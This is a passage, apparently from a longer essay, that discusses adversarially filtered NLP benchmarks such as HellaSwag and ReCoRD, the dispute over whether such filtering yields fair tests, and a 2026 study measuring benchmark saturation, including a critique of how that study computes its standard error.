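Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied filtering more systematically in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They filtered four existing tests, including Cosmos QA, with each of 18 models in turn. Filtering with stronger models generally lowered the scores of all but the weakest models. On MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored 80% to 90% before filtering, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. The drop was smaller on Cosmos QA, where most models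 stayed far above chance.

The results also depended on which model did the filtering. Models that came from the same pretrained model as the filter did much worse, and the ranking of the others changed from filter to filter. Filtering also kept a disproportionate number of questions on which annotators had disagreed, so some of a model's "errors" on a filtered test may be reasonable answers.

### The dispute over filtering

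Bowman and Dahl object that collecting a model's failures is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good test. Filtering can remove all the questions that test a skill the model has mastered, so the remaining questions no longer cover the whole task. It also rewards new models for being different from the filtering model rather than better. Suppose the filtering model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and the test consists of the other 20. A new model that gets those 20 right but misses 30 of the discarded 80 scores 100% on the test, although it would have scored 70% on the full set.

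They add that any model that makes mistakes could be given a test made up only of questions it gets wrong. The same is true of people. If a test keeps only the questions that one reader missed, an equally good reader who makes different mistakes will look far better.

The main argument for filtering is that fixed tests are flawed. *Dynabench* (2021) argues that models with superhuman scores still fail on simple examples, and presents a platform where people write questions to fool the best current models over several rounds. *HellaSwag* had already argued that tests must evolve along with models, and that a task is solved only when nobody can produce another hard test of it. On this view, a series of new gaps would be evidence that models still lack the ability, even if they catch up on each test in turn.

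*HellaSwag* also provides some evidence that filtering against one model exposes weaknesses that other models share. The researchers kept replacing the machine-written wrong endings that BERT easily recognised, until its accuracy stopped falling. Crowd workers then removed endings that seemed realistic. The new test was hard for other models too. An older network that had scored 59% on SWAG scored only 33.3% on HellaSwag.

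This is a good defence of filtering as a way to find weaknesses, but it does not make the size of the gap meaningful. Repeated rounds do not solve that problem, because each round selects questions that current models miss. Tedeschi and colleagues, whose 2023 paper disputed claims of superhuman reading, warn that adding many such questions may give rare events too much weight, and that question writers may concentrate on a few properties of the model. They also note that most Dynabench tasks had no human score in 2023, so no one could say how far models trailed people on them.

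### How wide the weakness is and how long it lasts

If people easily answer a set of questions and a model fails on them, the model has a real weakness, however researchers selected the questions. In the example of the ten drafts, all the published gaps are real. A test with a small sample could pass the 15-point threshold by luck, and a faulty answer key could add a few more points. But neither is likely to explain the 48-point gap on HellaSwag, where people agreed with the key on nearly every question.

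Selecting questions that people answer correctly and models miss hides how common such questions are. On ReCoRD, crowd workers correctly answered about 122,000 of the questions that SAN had missed, or 16% of all the questions generated. That share is a better measure of how widespread SAN's weakness was than the 51.5-point gap. But it doesn't account for any questions that SAN answered correctly and people would have missed, because nobody looked for those.

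These weaknesses have often been short-lived. Fine-tuned models outscored people on ReCoRD less than three years after it appeared. SuperGLUE's makers expected the remaining gaps on the two tasks it kept from GLUE to be hard to close, but Bowman and Dahl considered all eight tasks effectively saturated by 2021.

The most systematic data on saturation come from Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, who examined 60 text-based tests of many kinds. They call a test saturated when its best models can no longer be reliably told apart. Their index compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅:

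S = e^(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

SE is the standard error of the difference. S is close to 1 when the five scores are nearly the same and close to 0 when they are far apart. Of the 60 tests, 29 were highly saturated, meaning S was at least 0.7. The share was 42.9% among tests less than two years old and 54.5% among those more than five years old, a difference that was not statistically significant. Keeping the questions private made no clear difference, but only four tests had private questions. Tests written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age.

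The figure of nearly half is less reliable than it seems, because Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error from the square root of the number of questions to keep very large tests from dominating the results. On a test with 10,000 questions, scores of 95% and 93% give an index of 0.70, which counts as highly saturated. With the actual number of questions, the index would be almost zero, because a 2-point difference on so many questions is very unlikely to be chance. When the researchers made this change for every test, the order of the tests stayed much the same, but only 18.3% of them stayed in the same saturation category, out of five.

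A saturated test can still show a gap between models and people, because the index does not use human scores. If five models all scored about 60%, the test would count as saturated even if people scored 95%. The data suggest that many tests stop separating the best models within two years, but not that models match people by then. The comparison by age may understate how quickly tests become saturated, because the sample over-represents tests still in use.

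To find out whether models trail people in general, researchers would need questions chosen without looking at a model's answers. C3 and RACE come close, because examiners wrote their questions for language students. These are two of the tests on which the gap has closed or nearly closed.
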